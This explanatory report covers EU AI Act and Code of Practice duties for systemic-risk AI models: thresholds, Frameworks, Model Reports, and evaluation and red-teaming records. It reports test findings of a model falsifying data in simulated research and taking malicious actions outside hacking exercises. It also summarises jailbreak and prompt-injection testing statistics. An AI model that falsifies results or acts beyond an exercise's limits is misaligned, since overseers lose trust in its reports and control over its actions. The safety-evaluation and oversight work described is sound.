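# Documentation and audit requirements for systemic-risk assessments of general-purpose AI models

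## Which models are covered and what the law requires

Developers of the most capable AI models must by law assess and test for the large-scale harms their models could cause, and keep records of that work. The most detailed rules are in the European Union's AI Act, which has been in force since 1 August 2024. It applies to any company that places such a model on the EU market, including companies with no European base. The European Commission supervises these companies through its AI Office. California, New York and Illinois have laws with overlapping aims.

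The Act covers the subject in a few short articles. Most of the practical detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Signing it is voluntary for companies.

### Which models count

A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many different products. Under the Act, a model becomes an "AI system" once someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on GPT models. The legal definition of a general-purpose model sets no numerical threshold, but the European Commission's FAQ gives a rule of thumb: a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with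 a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on a large dataset takes roughly that much computation. The rule has exceptions, since a large model may be too narrow to qualify and a smaller one may be general enough.

The heavier duties apply to a much smaller group, general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at the time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Under Article 51, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* reproduces with its recitals, a model belongs to this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the general-purpose figure. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than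 10^25 operations, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of outside experts. It considers factors such as the number of users, the training data, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

The cumulative count of operations covers pre-training (the long first stage of training on bulk data), later fine-tuning, and the computation a company uses to generate synthetic training data that it keeps private.

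Training computation is a crude measure of what a model can do, but developers can estimate it in advance because they have to reserve the hardware. Article 52 relies on this when it requires the provider (the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name) to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to make this estimate before starting a large pre-training run, so the notification can arrive well before there is a finished model to test. A company gains little by failing to notify the Commission, which may designate the model once it finds out.

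A provider can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, despite the computation used to train it. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument and end only if the Commission accepts it. Safeguards generally do not support this argument, because a model that would pose a systemic risk without them is still classified as a systemic-risk model. If the Commission has designated a model, its provider can ask for a reassessment after six months but must give new reasons.

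Several rules settle less obvious cases:

- The Commission treats every version that a provider derives from one large pre-training run as the same model, even if the company sells it as a new one.
- A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation.
- Releasing a model as open source brings no exemption from the systemic-risk duties. Safeguards are harder to add once anyone can download the model, so the assessment may have to come before release.
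- Using a model only inside the company can count as placing it on the market, for instance when that use is essential to a service the company sells in the EU.

It is uncertain how many companies the numerical threshold will cover. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter assumed 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the threshold might soon stop singling out the most advanced models, citing estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, add measures of capability, or give providers a quick way to contest the presumption. The Commission can change the threshold and must do so when technological changes make it necessary. If the threshold stays the same while training gets cheaper,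 the rules will cover companies well behind the frontier, and an AI Office with limited staff will have to review their documentation too.

### The four duties, and what they leave out

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55(1) adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must:

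1. evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model or its safeguards fail;
2. assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, from the model's development, release or use;
3. track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay;
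4. protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft, leaks and unauthorised access.

The Act generally does not regulate research before a product reaches the market, but the duty to assess systemic risk covers risks that arise while the company is still developing the model.

"Evaluation", "assessment" and "audit" refer to different activities, though the terms are easily confused. In a model evaluation, for example, testers give a new model access to a replica of a company's network and watch whether it can break in. The testers may work for the provider or for an outside laboratory. In a risk assessment, the provider considers that result, who will have access to the model and how well its safeguards hold, and then concludes whether the risk of large-scale cyberattacks is acceptable. In an audit, an independent firm later checks the provider's records to see whether it ran the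 tests it had promised to run, and reports a conclusion.

Article 55(1) requires evaluation and assessment, but an independent audit is not among its four duties. A provider could hire an outside laboratory to attack its model and still have no independent opinion on whether it had met its legal obligations. The Commission can investigate that itself, and it has the power to demand documents and test the model.

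### What signing the Code does

The four duties are broadly worded. "Assess and mitigate" could mean a two-page memo or a year of laboratory work. The Code sets out more specific commitments. Of its three chapters, those on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, and the Safety and Security chapter applies only to those whose models carry systemic risk. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, endorsed the Code as adequate on 1 August 2025.

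Commentators disagree about the legal effect of signing the Code. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that the Code offers a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators would presume signatories who follow it comply with the Act. The Commission wrote in its questions and answers, while the Code was still in draft, that adherence is a way to demonstrate compliance but creates no such presumption. The Act supports the Commission. Article 55(2), as given in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, allows providers to rely on a code until a harmonised standard (a technical norm from Europe's standards bodies) is published, but grants the presumption only for compliance with such a standard. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025), a signatory can therefore still be fined, though the AI Office may take its commitments into account when setting the amount.

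Companies that do not sign the Code have the same four duties. They must show the Commission that they meet them by "alternative adequate means" and explain why those means are adequate. Latham & Watkins think the AI Office may in practice look for measures comparable to the Code's, but point out that requiring the Code itself would contradict its voluntary status. That seems right, and it means non-signatories have some freedom to choose their methods but must explain more.

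In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha, Cohere and Pleias. The list was initially longer, with about 26 early signatories reported in August 2025 (Kroet, 2025). xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show that it complies on transparency and copyright in another way.

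Meta is not on the list. It refused to sign in July 2025, citing legal uncertainties and measures that go "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* reported that Meta did sign a different code in July 2026, on marking AI-generated content. That code does not address systemic risk. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing from the list.

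The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* states that most providers with systemic-risk duties have signed the Code and are implementing it. The total number of signatures is a poor measure of coverage, because any provider of a general-purpose model can sign, but the safety chapter binds only those with systemic-risk models.

### Four risks and four steps

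Signatories must always examine four "specified" risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, above all the chance that a model makes such weapons easier to develop or use;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software on a large scale;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to distort what large numbers of people, or people in powerful positions, believe or do.

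The four specified risks are a minimum. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, and the Act's recitals mention many candidates, from the disruption of critical sectors to models that copy themselves. Unlike with these other risks, a provider must include the four in its analysis even if its own search did not identify them.

For each model, the provider then follows a four-step cycle set out in Measure 1.2 of the Code. It identifies the systemic risks the model could pose. It analyses each one using model evaluations and other evidence, such as research literature, incident records and scenarios of how harm might occur. It then decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards or tightens security and repeats the cycle, since a new safeguard may fail or cause new problems.

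Signatories must complete the cycle before they place a model on the market, and repeat it when later events undermine the conclusions. In between, they run lighter tests at points set in advance, for example after a certain amount of training or when more users get access. They also keep monitoring the model after release. They need not redo parts of an earlier assessment that still hold.

Providers have the most discretion in the third step. As CSET notes, companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. But they must write their criteria down beforehand, in measurable terms, in a standing document called the Framework, and then explain in a Model Report to the AI Office how the model met them. A company can still choose a lenient standard, though these requirements make it harder to loosen that standard quietly just before a launch.

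### When the duties apply

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for models placed on the market from that date. For the first year, the Commission had no power to enforce them. It held technical discussions with providers and promised to treat signatories who had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, as announced in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office still prefers to start with discussion and use its formal powers only if that fails.

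The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law adopted in July 2026, delayed the AI Act's main duties for "high-risk" AI systems but did not change the dates for general-purpose models. A system is high-risk because of its use, for example in hiring, policing or a medical device, whereas a model carries systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach. The high-risk duties were delayed partly because the technical standards for those systems were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive areas of use and from 2 August 2028 to those inside regulated products.

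Providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Because all versions from one pre-training run count as the same model, the 2027 date can also apply to versions released after August 2025. For example, if a company put a model on the EU market in June 2025 and released a much stronger version from the same run under a new name in late 2026, the newer version could still benefit from the 2027 date. The Commission accepts that this may be true of some current releases. Outsiders will often be unable to tell which ones, because the answer can depend on training details that companies do not publish.

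## The documents a provider must file and keep

The main records for a systemic-risk model are the technical documentation, the Framework and the Model Report. The AI Act requires the technical documentation, which describes how the provider built and tested the model, and the Code adds the other two. A provider that hasn't signed the Code must still produce the technical documentation, and would probably need something similar to the Framework and Model Report to show that its own methods are adequate.

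### Technical documentation

The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* has two sections listing the minimum contents of the technical documentation. Section 1 applies to every general-purpose model. The provider must describe the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, licence, release date and acceptable-use policy. It must also explain the main design choices and the reasons for them, where the training data came from and how the provider cleaned it, how much computation the training took, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The level of detail can vary with the model's size and risk profile.

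Section 2 adds three items for models with systemic risk:

- the provider's evaluation strategies and results, including its criteria, its metrics and its method for identifying limitations;
- where applicable, its arrangements for adversarial testing by its own staff or outsiders, and the adaptations it made to the model, such as fine-tuning;
- where applicable, the system architecture, meaning how the software components build on or feed into each other.

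All of these items are descriptive, so a provider could complete them for a dangerous model without stating whether it considered the risk acceptable. A provider of a systemic-risk model can hardly leave the second item blank, despite the words "where applicable", because Article 55(1) requires adversarial testing.

The provider keeps this documentation up to date and gives it to the AI Office on request. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), in the final text of its Safety and Security chapter, expands Section 2 into four detailed descriptions that a signatory must have ready. They cover the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems (as far as the company knows about it), the model evaluations and the safety measures.

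### The Framework

A signatory writes one Framework for all its models. Besides a general description of the company's procedures for assessing and reducing risk, it must contain:

- the points during development and use at which the company will run its lighter tests, and why it chose them;
- the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, including the risk tiers (measurable levels of capability or risk), and the safeguards that each tier would call for;
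- a forecast of when the company will have a model in a higher tier than any of its existing models;
- whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to go ahead with a model, and by what process;
- who in the company is responsible for managing systemic risk;
- how the company updates the Framework and who has to approve the changes.

The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must state the assumptions behind it. The forecast gives the AI Office some warning, though the Code attaches no consequence to a poor one.

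The company must assign four roles: overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) found that the definitions of these roles needed clarification more than any other part of the commitment, so it offers a detailed checklist for assigning them. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has published an example of a full Framework for an invented developer. METR drew it mainly from the Code but warns that it may not fully comply. A new provider could borrow its structure but would still have to set its own criteria for acceptable risk.

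The signatory must assess its Framework at least once every 12 months, counted from the model's release. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the Framework has become inadequate or that it is not following the Framework. Such grounds could include a serious incident, a near miss, a major change in how the signatory develops models, or evidence that a safeguard is becoming less effective.

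In the assessment, the company first considers whether its procedures suit the risks, given how it expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. It then lists every instance in which it failed to follow the Framework, with the reasons, and draws up a plan if there is a danger of further failures. No independent auditor has to check the assessment. The Code requires the company to give the AI Office the Framework and every update, without redactions, within five business days of internal approval. It does not separately require the company to send the assessment, so the list of failures could stay inside the company until the AI Office asks for it.

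### The Model Report

The Model Report covers one model, or several if the AI Office could not understand one without the others. Samwald and colleagues divide its contents among five measures:

- **Measure 7.1** covers the model itself: how the company trained it, how people use it or are likely to use it, and how the versions on the market differ in their risks and safeguards. The company also supplies the principles it wants the model to follow, the topics on which the model should refuse requests, and the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's first message).
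- **Measure 7.2** covers the reasons for going ahead: why the company considers the risks acceptable, what would undermine that conclusion and how it took the decision.
- **Measure 7.3** covers the risk assessment, including the test results, the safeguards and their limits, and the protection against theft.
- **Measure 7.4** covers outside work. The company attaches available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers, or explains why no external evaluator took part.
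- **Measure 7.5** covers anything about the model that changes the wider risk picture, such as a new architecture that makes training far more efficient, or written reasoning that people find harder to follow than before.

Some of the required information would be difficult to learn any other way. Measure 7.1 requires the company to describe its own use of the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Measure 7.3 requires it to outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, how more advanced models may differ and what new safeguards it plans. The AI Office is to treat these plans as subject to change, so a company can alter them without breaking a commitment.

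### A worked example

Suppose that an invented company, Halden, is training H1, its first model with systemic risk. It has signed the Code and plans to release H1 in the EU on 1 June 2027. Leaving public holidays aside, its timetable could look like this:

| Date | What Halden does | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | Works out that the training run will exceed 10^25 operations | |
| 18 January 2027 | Notifies the Commission | Two weeks after learning this |
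| 15 February 2027 | Approves its Framework | Four weeks after notification, and at least two weeks before release |
| 22 February 2027 | Gives the AI Office the Framework | Five business days after approval |
| 1 June 2027 | Releases H1 and gives the AI Office the Model Report | By the time of release |
| 1 December 2027 | Gives the AI Office an updated Report | Six months after the first one |
| 1 June 2028 | Completes its assessment of the Framework | 12 months after release |
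| 1 June 2037 | May discard the detailed files on H1 | At least ten years after release |

Here the four-week limit decides when the Framework is due. The two-week limit matters only if release comes less than six weeks after notification. If Halden had notified the Commission on 4 May and kept the same release date, the four-week limit would have fallen on 1 June, but the two-week limit would have required an approved Framework by 18 May.

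Halden therefore settles its criteria in February, probably before it has the final test results. It can still change them in May, but it would have to record the change and the reason.

The Report has a looser deadline. Halden may deliver it up to 15 business days late, in this case by 22 June, if the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith. If it does delay, it must promptly send an interim Report with its reasons for going ahead (Measure 7.2) and any changes in the risks (Measure 7.5). For those three weeks, the public could be using H1 while the AI Office was still waiting for the detailed test results. Even a Report that is on time can arrive on the day of release. Halden uses the Report to inform the AI Office of a decision it has already made, and does not have to wait for approval.

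### Updates and retention

Halden must update the Report before December if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for H1's safety. The Code gives these examples:

- one of the conditions that the company itself listed as undermining its case has come about;
- the model's abilities, tendencies or tools have changed materially, or will do so, for example through further training or more computation when it runs;
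- people are using the model, or building it into products, in materially different ways;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one;
- new evidence or better test methods suggest that the original assessment was materially wrong.

The time allowed depends on who caused the change. If Halden decides to let H1 operate users' computers, and the change is significant enough to require an update, it must repeat the full assessment and finish the updated Report before releasing the feature. If outside researchers publish a paper that casts doubt on Halden's tests, Halden only has to complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time". It then has five business days from its management's approval of the update to give the AI Office the new version, so a slow internal process can delay the filing without Halden missing a fixed deadline.

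The six-monthly update applies to the company's most capable models on the market. The company can skip it if the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed since the last Report, or if it will release a more capable model in less than a month. The third exception, for models "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, is explained below. Once the company has newer, more capable models on the market than H1, it can stop regular updates for H1 even if millions of people still use it, but it must still make the event-based updates.

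OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its full Framework, describes the six-monthly duty more loosely than the Code does. OpenAI undertakes to "determine whether to update" the Report every six months, and sees no need for an update if the model's capabilities have not "materially changed". The Code requires an update unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools are all unchanged. Under OpenAI's wording, a model with the same capabilities but new tools might not get a six-monthly update. The full Framework that OpenAI must give the AI Office may be stricter. If it is not, the AI Office could easily raise the discrepancy.

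Each updated Report or Framework comes with a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what the company changed and why. OpenAI says it will publish the changelog for material updates to its public summary within 30 days. A reviewer can use a changelog to see whether a company responded to a bad result by tightening its safeguards or by rewriting its argument.

The ten-year retention period in Measure 10.1 clearly covers the four detailed files on architecture, integration, evaluations and safety measures. It less clearly covers the signatory's other records, including its key decisions on risk and its reasons for choosing particular methods. The Code mentions these only after the sentence on retention and sets no separate period for them. A cautious company would keep everything for ten years, since the reasons for a decision are probably harder to reconstruct than a model's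 architecture.

### Who sees what

The AI Office receives the Framework and the Model Report automatically. It receives the Framework unredacted, and the company may redact the Report only where national security laws that apply to the company require it. The company cannot redact either document to protect trade secrets, but the AI Office must handle what it receives under the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the Act.

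The company keeps the technical documentation, the detailed files and the records of key decisions, and submits them only when the AI Office requests them. It need not keep the records of decisions in one place, as long as it can compile them when asked. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models.

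The public is entitled to much less. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of the Framework and the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A published summary of a Model Report must still describe, in general terms, the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The Code does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so the company decides first.

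In practice the largest developers publish more than a summary of this kind. OpenAI wrote in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) that it publishes system cards, which are public reports on a model's testing and safeguards, with its major releases. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has a changelog and sections on internal use of the models, biological and cyber capabilities, threat modelling and safeguards. But it groups its main capability tests under OpenAI's own categories of biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which do not include harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four specified risks. Even a long and informative system card is therefore not necessarily a summary of what the company told the AI Office.

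### Reliefs for small companies

Small and medium-sized companies, and the slightly larger "small mid-caps", may give less detail in the Model Report "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints". They can also divide responsibility for risk more simply, for example by putting one board member in charge of oversight where a large company would set up a committee. They may ask the AI Office for help working with outside evaluators. They must still have a Framework, file a Report and meet the deadlines.

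The reduction in detail for small companies is open to criticism because, under the same chapter, the level of detail should be proportionate to the risk, and a model is no less risky because its developer has few employees. A small company with a highly capable model could file a thin Report when the AI Office needed a thorough one. The words "to the extent necessary" offer some protection, since a company that could afford to train the model will find it hard to argue that it lacks the resources to describe its tests.

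### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The more important relief lets a company compare a new model with a "safe reference model". If the new model poses no more of a particular risk, some of the duties for that risk no longer apply. Each risk is compared separately, so a model could qualify for relief on cyber offence but not on biological weapons.

The reference model must meet three conditions in Appendix 2. It must have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and had a Report submitted to the AI Office, unless it was on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025. The company must know enough about the model, which is assumed if the company developed it. There must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

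The new model must then meet three conditions of its own. First, the company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm. Second, the new model scores no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks (short standard tests), apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. Third, the company knows of no other difference, such as in the safeguards, that would materially increase the risk. The company must allow a wide enough margin for errors in the comparison.

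If a model qualifies for a given risk, the company does not have to have independent external evaluators test it for that risk, or give them free access after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the six-monthly updates also stop. The company does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report for such a model, or of the Framework if all its models qualify. The company must still file the Model Report, with an explanation of how the model meets the conditions.

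This relief makes sense because developers often release smaller, cheaper models that can do less than the ones they already sell. If each needed a full set of outside tests, scarce evaluators would spend their time on the models least likely to cause a catastrophe.

A provider can lose this relief if the reference model turns out to be unsafe. Suppose Halden trains a smaller model, H2, in a separate run and releases it in February 2028 with H1 as its reference for cyber offence. On 3 April 2028, Halden learns that H1 can break into well-defended networks, an ability Halden's tests had missed. H1 can no longer serve as a safe reference, so Halden has six months, until 3 October, either to find another reference model for H2 or to complete all the work it skipped, including the external evaluation.

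Halden cannot ignore the danger until October. The Code counts a reference model as a "similar model", so a serious incident or near miss with H1 can require an earlier update to H2's Report. If the risks from H2 are no longer acceptable, Halden must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model. But the update has no fixed deadline, and Halden itself judges whether the news about H1 undermines the case for H2. Independent evaluators could help answer that question quickly, though the exemption means they may never have had access to H2. A shorter period for external tests would make sense when a reference model fails because of a newly discovered danger.

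Appendix 2 also allows a model from before July 2025 to serve as a reference even if it never went through the full assessment, which could weaken the comparison. This is probably a small problem, because a model no more capable than one from early 2025 is now far behind the frontier.

Chains of comparisons are more worrying, because a company may disregard a minor gain in capability at each step, and several minor gains can add up to a large one. The text does not expressly stop a company from using H2 as the reference for H3, and H3 for H4. The AI Office could guard against this by checking the justification in each Report against the first model in the chain as well as the latest.

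### Confidential filing or publication

The best argument for confidential filing is that it lets the AI Office ask for more information. A Model Report can describe a safeguard's weaknesses, which would help attackers if published. It can also include the company's plans for its next models and a new method that makes training cheaper, which would help competitors, including those with no interest in safety. If everything companies filed became public, they would have reason to write as little as possible.

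In a statement that the Future of Life Institute published with the chapter, the experts who led the drafting wrote that these filings would give the AI Office "unique information" about how companies manage risk. They urged the office to use this information in closer cooperation with other governments, while respecting trade secrets and security.

The AI Office's small staff can check only so much, but publishing results allows academics, rival developers and customers to look for mistakes and compare companies. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that a safety assessment depends on findings and also on choices, such as what "safe" means, when an evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. Martino Lena argues that companies do not have to disclose these as decisions, and proposes a public taxonomy (a common classification)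 that would make them visible without prescribing what companies should choose.

This claim is largely right about what the public can see, but it goes too far about what the AI Office can see of signatories. Signatories have to justify their criteria in the Framework, explain the decision to proceed in the Model Report, and keep a record of their key decisions for the AI Office. A common classification would also help the AI Office, which otherwise has to compare companies that each use their own definitions.

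Developers accept at least part of the case for openness. In December 2025, Anthropic explained why it had endorsed California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework. It wrote that companies like itself "should be transparent about how they assess and manage these risks". OpenAI's public summary of its Framework also serves as its framework under the Californian law, so a duty in one jurisdiction is already making information available in the other.

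A company's obligations can remain unclear even when it has more documents. Anthropic has a compliance framework for its legal duties and a separate voluntary policy that may go further or just differ. OpenAI has a similar pair. In both cases, readers have to work out which promises a regulator could enforce.

Confidentiality is justified for the full Model Report, but it is a poor reason to publish nothing, because Measure 10.2 already lets companies remove trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. A better rule would require companies to publish a summary for every model with systemic risk, including those that rely on a reference model, and to give the AI Office a reason for each omission. The summary could also name the reference model. At present, outsiders who discover a danger in one model may be unable to tell which other models the company released using it as a reference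 model.

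## What must be recorded about tests and red-teaming

Test results are the main evidence in a Model Report, but a score on its own is hard to interpret. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored 59 percent on a virology test, the same as the older o1. That version asked for one correct answer per question. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must pick out every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent, an improvement that the equal scores on the first version did not show. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the first version may have been too easy to show a difference between the two models.

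Annex XI of the EU AI Act lets providers use public test protocols or other methods, and largely leaves open how detailed their records must be. The Code is much more specific about what its signatories must record.

### Results, methods and comparisons

Measure 7.3, as Samwald and colleagues drafted it, requires the Model Report to include all test results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. An unfavourable result is plainly relevant, so a company cannot run a test in five ways and report only the most reassuring outcome. But the company judges which results are relevant, and the AI Office will struggle to notice that a result is missing if it never knew the result existed.

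The rule covers many kinds of test that a company might use, including question sets, simulations, red-teaming (adversarial testing) and human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. The company must also do some open-ended testing, in case the model has abilities that nobody thought to look for.

For each evaluation, the company describes:

- the tasks, and how it ran them;
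- how it scored the answers;
- how it handled elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full abilities, for example with better prompts or tools;
- how the scores compare with human scores (where applicable), between versions of the model and between test settings.

The documentation should explain how answers were scored, partly because another AI model often grades them. Readers then need to know which model was used and whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts. Refusals also complicate scoring, because a model that declines to answer a question about pathogens gets no marks even if it knows the answer. Testers can use a version without refusal training, or count every refusal as correct to get an upper limit, but the two methods can give very different scores.

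Human scores help readers see what a result means in practice. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemistry and biology scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. Reed and colleagues disclose that their comparison is flawed because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did.

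A human baseline can also mislead if readers don't know who the people were or how long they had. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on tests for models that interpret images. Only 49 reports gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. These were not tests of dangerous capabilities, but comparing a biologist who had two minutes per question with a model that had an hour would be just as misleading.

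A Model Report should identify the version of each test as well as the version of the model, because comparisons between models are unreliable when the test changes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that most scores from earlier cards are not directly comparable with its own, because OpenAI has since changed its datasets, graders and policies. Within three weeks of the release, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test that it had configured wrongly and added results from updated versions of its alignment tests.

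### What five samples can show

The company must attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Because the samples are random, the company cannot choose only favorable ones. For a long task, a sample can be a trajectory, which is the full record of the model's steps. The company must also include any other trajectory that materially affects the understanding of a risk, and supply a "sufficiently large number" of further samples if the AI Office asks.

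Five samples are often enough to expose a gross fault, such as a grader that marks correct answers wrong or a model that refuses every question, but they will probably miss rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful in 1 percent of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in five random runs is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5 percent. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes at least 299 runs, the smallest *n* for which 0.99^*n* is no more than 0.05.

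Tests of GPT-6 Astra show how widely real rates vary. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated hacking exercises, and in 60 of 499 runs the model took malicious actions outside the exercise, such as attacks on open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. OpenAI published all four results, and the table applies the same calculation to each.

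| Behaviour | Share of runs | Chance of seeing it in five samples | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol falsifies data | 36% | 89% | 7 |
| Astra acts outside the exercise | 12% | 47% | 24 |
| Invented example | 1% | 5% | 299 |
| Astra acts outside the exercise despite a clearer ban | 0.4% | 2% | 748 |
| Astra falsifies data | 0.17% | 0.8% | 1,761 |

These figures hold only if readers recognise the behaviour on sight, and they may well miss subtle sabotage. Raising the minimum for every test would still be a mistake, because a Report may cover dozens of evaluations and AI Office staff could not read 299 long trajectories from each. They can use the five samples to check whether the company's grading makes sense, rely on the reported totals for how often the behaviour occurs, and ask for hundreds more samples where a rare failure could be catastrophic.

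### How much a score can vary

A model's score also depends on which tasks were in the test. Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 tasks drawn at random from all those the company could have set. The usual 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.096, or about 10 percentage points either way, so the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 70 percent. If the company had promised extra safeguards at 65 percent, a score of 60 percent would not show that the model was below that level.

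The company needs four times as many tasks to halve the margin of error. Repeating the same 100 tasks reduces the effect of chance in the model's answers, but not in the choice of tasks. Smaller tests have wider margins. The system card for Claude Opus 4 reported a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, and a score of 60 percent on a set that size would have a margin of about 17 points.

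The formula covers only random error. It leaves out the effects of a bad prompt, a software bug, or test answers that leaked into the training data, any of which can shift every score in the same direction.

### The quality standard

Appendix 3 of the Code requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts. The first is internal validity, which means the result must be accurate for the setting in which the company ran the test. Samwald and colleagues list ways to show this, such as using large enough samples, repeating runs under varied conditions, and taking steps to keep test questions out of the training data.

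External validity is how well a result reflects the model's behaviour outside the test. The company can support it by documenting how the test environment differs from the real one. For one test, which replayed its staff's past coding tasks with simulated tools, OpenAI also tested how realistic its simulation was. It showed a judge model pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge picked Astra's simulated record as the real one 42.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean it did no better than chance.

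The last part is reproducibility, meaning that other researchers can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. This conflicts with the need to keep test questions secret, since a published test can end up in the next model's training data. Under the Code, the company can instead release the test data and code securely to the AI Office.

The standard applies to the full risk assessment, but not to the lighter tests that a company runs in between.

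### Matching the attacker

Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. The Code therefore requires testers to at least match the elicitation abilities of the likely misusers in the company's own risk scenario. Their elicitation must also at least match the way people will normally use the model, including its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model plan, act and check its work).

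The scenario determines how hard the testers have to try. If the company is worried about a state-backed hacking group, its testers may need to fine-tune the model and give it a large computing budget. If it is worried only about curious amateurs, ordinary prompts might be enough. A company could make its tests easier by writing a scenario that understates the threat, so a reviewer should read the scenario before looking at the score.

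Safeguards need separate tests, and Appendix 3.3 requires these to be more thorough the more the company relies on a safeguard to call the risk acceptable. The tests must include attacks such as jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals). The company must consider whether the safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has got round it, and how likely it is to become less effective. In the Model Report, the company then compares the risks with safeguards in place against the risks from the fully elicited model.

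The results of these tests depend heavily on the number of attempts. If a jailbreak works once in 100 tries, an attacker who can make 15 independent tries has a 14 percent chance of success. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in such attacks, tested Astra with 1,810 attacks in which text from an untrusted source is meant to redirect the model towards a harmful action. OpenAI reported an estimated success rate of 8.5 percent over 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the number of attempts, readers could not compare that figure with the result of a test that allowed one try, or use it to judge the risk from a criminal who makes thousands.

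### Testers, access and time

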